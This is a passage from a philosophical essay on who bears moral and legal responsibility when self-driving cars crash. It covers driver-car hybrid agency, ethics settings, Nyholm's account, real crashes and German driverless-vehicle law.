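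The proof also assumes that each machine's behaviour is a mixture of a policy aligned with humans and one of its own, that parties have some foresight of an outcome exactly when they have some effect on it, and that the loop settles into a single stable state. The network Loh and Loh describe may meet these assumptions in places. For example, a car and driver that monitor each other form a loop of two, for which the limit is only 0.5. But the theorem applies only to outcomes that nobody outside the loop affects. The engineers who wrote the car's software affect nearly everything it does, so the theorem covers a collision only if we leave them out of the model, and the purpose of the network was to include them.

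The second condition is harder to accept. Suppose I put one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spin the cylinder, point the gun at a stranger and pull the trigger. If it fires, my share of the responsibility can be no more than a sixth, because that was the probability of the outcome. Nobody else contributed, so five sixths of the responsibility is missing, even though no machine made a decision. A speeding driver who hits a child would bear an even smaller share. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that legitimate divisions always exist below their limit, but this assumes that the contributors' foresight adds up to at least one, which is false in the revolver case.

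A defender of the network can also reject the requirement that the shares add up to one. If each party is responsible according to its own capacities, we have no reason to expect a fixed total. A tester who skipped a test is no less at fault because a colleague also skipped one, and there is no common unit for adding an engineer's moral fault to a manufacturer's legal liability. Loh has not replied to the theorem, but this answer follows from his and Janina Loh's view that responsibility depends on capacities and comes in degrees.

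Money is different because damages have a total. If a court awards the woman's family a million euros, the payments must add up to a million. But the family need not wait for the court to work out each party's exact share. Under joint and several liability, which Tibebu and Shemtaga cite as a precedent for distributed accountability, the family can claim the whole sum from any liable party and leave that party to recover the others' shares from them.

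## The driver and the car as one responsible unit

The parties in Loh and Loh's responsibility network mostly answer separately, but Loh and Loh treat two of them, the driver and the car, as a unit. The abstract of *Autonomy and Responsibility in Hybrid Systems* gives the main steps of the argument. Schwendinger (2024), in *It wasn't me. Responsibility for accidents with autonomous vehicles*, a master's thesis from the University of Vienna, summarises the chapter and adds its reason for keeping the makers out of certain decisions. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

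1. The driver and the self-driving car form a hybrid system.
2. This unit can bear a shared responsibility that differs from the responsibility of the other parties in the network.
3. Traffic rules do not settle every morally relevant decision on the road. Some dilemmas remain.
4. The makers should not settle these dilemmas for the driver, because that would be paternalism.
5. The car cannot settle them itself, because it has no moral autonomy.
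6. So, as long as there is something like a driver, she has to answer for these decisions.

The abstract omits the step about the car. Schwendinger credits the whole argument to Janina Loh, but the pages he cites for the hybrid system and the driver's role are from the joint chapter, so those parts are by both authors.

According to Schwendinger's summary, a hybrid system consists of distinguishable agents that are each at least partly autonomous. A shared goal, such as getting from A to B, makes them a "plural subject". Within it, the car, together with its developers and manufacturer, is responsible for standard driving, and the driver is responsible for the moral decisions. Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, draws a similar line between computation, at which AI excels, and social and moral judgement, which still needs people.

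### A child, a cyclist and a wall

In Avnet Silica's *Interview with Janina Loh*, Janina Loh describes small children running out from behind a parked car in a residential area. An approaching car can avoid them only by pulling left into an eighty-year-old man on a bicycle. Suppose there is one child, five metres ahead, and the car is travelling at the 50 km/h limit. If it reacts within a fifth of a second and brakes at 8 m/s², about as hard as a dry road allows, it will still hit the child at roughly 45 km/h. It could also steer left and hit the cyclist, or steer right into a wall and injure its owner. Suppose too that the traffic rules permit all three options.

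Loh and Loh hold the makers responsible for whether the car detected the child as early as it could, braked at once and kept to the speed limit, and the driver responsible for the choice between the child, the cyclist and herself. But she can't make that choice in the moment. If she needs one second to react, the car travels almost fourteen metres in that time, and the child is five metres away. Janina Loh says in the interview that drivers today react by reflex, without the time or information for an ethical decision.

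The driver therefore has to decide beforehand. Schwendinger reads the chapter as calling for individual "ethics settings", preferences that the driver enters before a journey and the car applies in an emergency. The driver might specify how much risk to herself she will accept to spare other people.

This gives the argument an advantage over the network alone. If the car spares its owner and hits the child, the owner, unlike Sparrow's officer, can tell the parents why, because the car followed her ranking. She still can't explain why the car didn't detect the child sooner.

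### Whose choice it should be

The Conversation's *Should your robot driver kill you to save a child's life?* similarly warns of "paternalism by design" if engineers answer deeply personal moral questions for drivers. It compares engineers with doctors, who have to respect a patient's wishes. Schwendinger cites a survey about such a dilemma in which 44% of respondents wanted the driver or passenger to decide, 33% the lawmaker and 12% the manufacturer.

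The comparison with medicine is weak, however, because a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks her own life, whereas a driver who tells her car to protect her no matter what risks the lives of others. Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. A rule that stops the owner from sacrificing the cyclist is for the cyclist's good, so it isn't paternalistic. The argument supports letting the owner choose the wall, but not letting her choose between the child and the cyclist.

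Free choice may also leave everyone worse off. Schwendinger reports an argument by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller that personal settings create a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person does best by being selfish but all would do better if nobody were. Suppose, using invented figures, that each driver's yearly risk of death is 4 in a million if all cars minimise total harm and 6 in a million if all cars protect their occupants. A driver who alone switches to self-protection lowers her risk to 3, while one who alone doesn't switch faces a risk of 7. Each driver therefore has a reason to switch whatever the others do, and everyone ends up with a risk of 6 instead of 4.

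Johannes Himmelreich replies that lawmakers can change these incentives and that cooperation can emerge without a uniform setting. He proposes a dial that links two choices, so that a passenger who wants to arrive sooner has to accept a car that gives more weight to other people's interests. A limited choice of this kind is the most defensible version of Loh and Loh's proposal, because it leaves the driver responsible for a choice of her own without letting her pick victims. Hölzer (2025) reports in *Enter Technico* that Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, by contrast, hold that "we the people" have to decide whom to save.

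Some engineers doubt that the dilemmas need to arise. Schwendinger describes a proposal by Rolf Johansson and Jonas Nilsson that an automated car should choose its speed and distance so that it can always handle a surprise. Human drivers already have this duty near a school, where they can't excuse a collision by saying that a child ran out. In the example above, the same car at 30 km/h would hit the child at about 14 km/h instead of 45 km/h, which would do more good than any setting that ranks victims. But a car slow enough to rule out every collision would hardly be worth having, and even routine driving distributes risk, since a car that gives a cyclist more room moves closer to oncoming traffic.

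Drivers also set the speed. In the first known fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in Florida in 2016, the driver's last action was to set the cruise control to 74 miles an hour where the limit was 65. Schwendinger proposes to divide responsibility according to speed, with more going to whoever lets the vehicle go faster. This fits Loh and Loh's graded concept of responsibility well, and it means the driver answers for a choice she understands.

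### How the unit can answer if the car cannot

If the car can't bear responsibility, it is unclear how joining it to a driver produces a unit that can. The usual precedent is companies. Many philosophers accept that a company can be responsible in its own right because it has goals, procedures for reaching decisions and people who can explain those decisions. In the unit of driver and car, by contrast, only the driver can explain what the unit does.

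"Plural subject" is also a demanding term. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert, who made it familiar, uses the example of two people out for a walk together. If one strides ahead without a word, the other is entitled to complain, because they have committed themselves to walking together. A car has made no such commitment. It drives to the supermarket because its owner entered the address, and it isn't entitled to complain if she gets out halfway.

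A real crash shows that a driver and car cannot be blamed as a unit when the driver is incapacitated. In the Goethe-Institut's *Self-driving Cars A Question of Individual Cases?*, an interviewee discusses a driver near Aschaffenburg who had an unforeseeable stroke. His car went on into town at high speed and killed a young woman and her child. German lawyers still discuss the case because a lane-keeping system had held the car on the road. Driver and car together did what neither would have done alone, so if a hybrid system can be responsible over and above its driver, this one should have been. Yet nobody in it could be blamed. German law makes the owner's side pay regardless of fault, because a car is a permitted hazard that someone has brought onto the road, so victims can be compensated even when nobody is to blame.

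*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* rejects the view that humans and machines can form collective agents in which the machine carries part of the responsibility. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partly responsible either. They also doubt that thinking in terms of groups helps much with learning machines, since a group of people lacks the same knowledge and control that a single person lacks.

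The best reply comes from Janina Loh's *Responsibility and Robot Ethics*, which holds that a responsible collective can assign its members partial, full or no responsibility. The car could then have none, and Hakli and Mäkelä's conditional claim would not be an objection, but the driver would carry all of the unit's responsibility. This is less harsh than it sounds, because the unit bears only part of the responsibility for the crash. In the dilemma, the owner is responsible for how the car ranked the people in its way, and the engineers, who are outside the unit, are responsible for how well it detected them.

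The driver-car unit otherwise has little role in the account, but Allan Hanson's idea of extended agency, which Schwendinger also discusses, suggests one. A person with a gun can do things that a person without one cannot, and so is responsible for more. Similarly, the owner of a car with ethics settings can decide in advance what an ordinary driver leaves to reflex. On this reading, the term "hybrid system" describes what the driver can do, and only the driver is responsible. Coeckelbergh and Janina Loh's objection to naming a hybrid as the bearer of responsibility would then no longer apply. But this claim is weaker than the one in the chapter's abstract, where the unit itself "can assume a shared responsibility".

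### Which humans are in charge

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, reaches a similar result without treating the driver and the car as one responsible unit. He grants that an automated car is an agent of a kind, because it pursues goals, follows rules and defers to someone who can stop it or take over. But it can't discuss its reasons or defend them against criticism. Nyholm compares it to a child who robs a bank on an adult's initiative. The child may hold the gun and do most of the work, but the adult is responsible because he started the robbery and supervises it. Likewise, the humans who initiate, supervise and manage what a car does are responsible for it.

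There may be several such humans. After the Florida crash, Tesla said the customer is "always in control and responsible". When one of Google's test cars hit a bus in the same year, Google admitted some responsibility. Nyholm thinks a person who supervises the car and is ready to take over is responsible, but if the makers monitor the car and keep updating it to drive as they think it should, responsibility lies mainly with them. A privately owned car that its maker keeps updating falls between the two, since the owner chooses the destination and the company determines how the car gets there.

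Nyholm doesn't settle such cases, but he suggests asking who supervises the car, who can stop it, whose preferences about driving style it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands roughly how it works. In the dilemma, the owner can stop the car on an ordinary day, while the company understands it better. Whose preferences the car follows depends on whether it has ethics settings. If it does, it follows the owner's ranking. If it has no such settings, or if nearly everyone leaves them at the factory defaults, it follows the company's ranking, and the case for making the owner answer for that ranking largely disappears. Schwendinger notes that manufacturers might still welcome ethics settings, because the settings could pass liability on to drivers.

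Identifying the humans in charge may not satisfy the victims either. Schwendinger cites Roos de Jong's reply to Nyholm. De Jong doubts that Nyholm's approach closes the "retribution gap", John Danaher's term for cases where people want to punish someone for a harm but no one is a fitting target.

### Drivers who are not driving

Mark Coeckelbergh argued in 2016 that automation undermines the conditions under which drivers can be responsible. Drivers need control and knowledge, and they also need to perceive other people on the road as people to whom they owe something. Someone who lets the car drive becomes less engaged with the road and, over time, loses the skill of driving. If the car does everything, its user is a passenger, and we don't hold passengers responsible for what the driver does. Partial automation does little to solve this, since people who seldom drive pay less attention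 when they have to.

In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had failed to identify her, and the backup driver was watching a television show. According to Schwendinger, prosecutors charged the backup driver with negligent homicide, while Uber faced no criminal charges. The driver was partly to blame, because she had neglected her one task. But she was also the last of many people involved, and her job was to watch a machine that usually needed no help. A defender of the responsibility gap can say that treating such people as drivers merely finds someone to blame. According to Nyholm's summary, Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin think it unfair to expect users to watch closely enough to prevent rare accidents. They also think it unfair to blame only those whose cars happen to hit someone, since all users impose the same risk. They would make all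 users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance.

Ethics settings answer part of this. The owner can choose them calmly at home, so it doesn't matter that she is reading when the child runs out. She knows what she is choosing and fully controls the choice. But the child and the cyclist are then only entries in a menu, which strengthens Coeckelbergh's worry about perceiving others. Matthias could also object, as he did with the lift manufacturer, that she doesn't have enough control, because she controls only the policy and not the crash itself.

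Loh and Loh can reply that choosing a policy is enough for responsibility. Nyholm gives a reason to agree. Someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that works at random can't plead that its behaviour was unpredictable. But the same reasoning also applies to the makers. If the owner must answer for the child because she chose a ranking, the engineers must answer because they chose an error rate, and they knew far more about it than she did. The argument for holding the driver responsible therefore makes it hard to excuse anyone else who set the car's behaviour in advance.

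### Cars with nobody at the wheel

The argument holds only "as long as there is something like a driver". One interpretation of this comes from Germany's Road Traffic Act, which since 2017 has counted a person who switches on an automated driving function as the driver, even if she isn't steering. The law allows her to turn her attention away, but she has to be ready to take over when the car signals her to.

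The passenger in a driverless taxi has no such role. Waymo opened its driverless taxi service in Phoenix to the public in 2020, and according to Schwendinger, such services were running in several American and Chinese cities by 2022. In 2026 they are an ordinary commercial service in parts of both countries. Passengers choose little more than the destination, so Loh and Loh's argument gives no reason to hold them answerable for what the taxi does in an emergency.

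Someone still has to decide how a driverless car behaves. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped on top of her. Then it pulled over, as its software required, and dragged her about six metres. The company had chosen that manoeuvre in advance as a safety measure. After the accident, California suspended the company's permit.

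Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021, and the Road Traffic Act divides the driver's tasks among three parties. The manufacturer has to show that the vehicle is safe and secure against attack. The keeper, usually the operating company, has to maintain it and make sure that a technical supervisor oversees it. The technical supervisor is a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. If a fallen tree blocks the lane and the vehicle can get past only by crossing a solid line, it stops and waits for the supervisor's approval. Victims can claim damages from the keeper whether or not anyone was at fault.

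The technical supervisor is something like a driver when there is time to ask her for a decision. She can be held responsible for letting the vehicle cross the line. But the law doesn't require her to watch every vehicle constantly, and there would be no time to ask her about a child five metres ahead. For such cases, the Act requires the vehicle's accident-avoidance system to put human life above everything else. If the system can't avoid endangering people, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics such as age. A driverless car in Germany therefore may not spare the child instead of the cyclist on the grounds that the cyclist is eighty. Parliament is responsible for that rule, and the engineers for what the car does instead.
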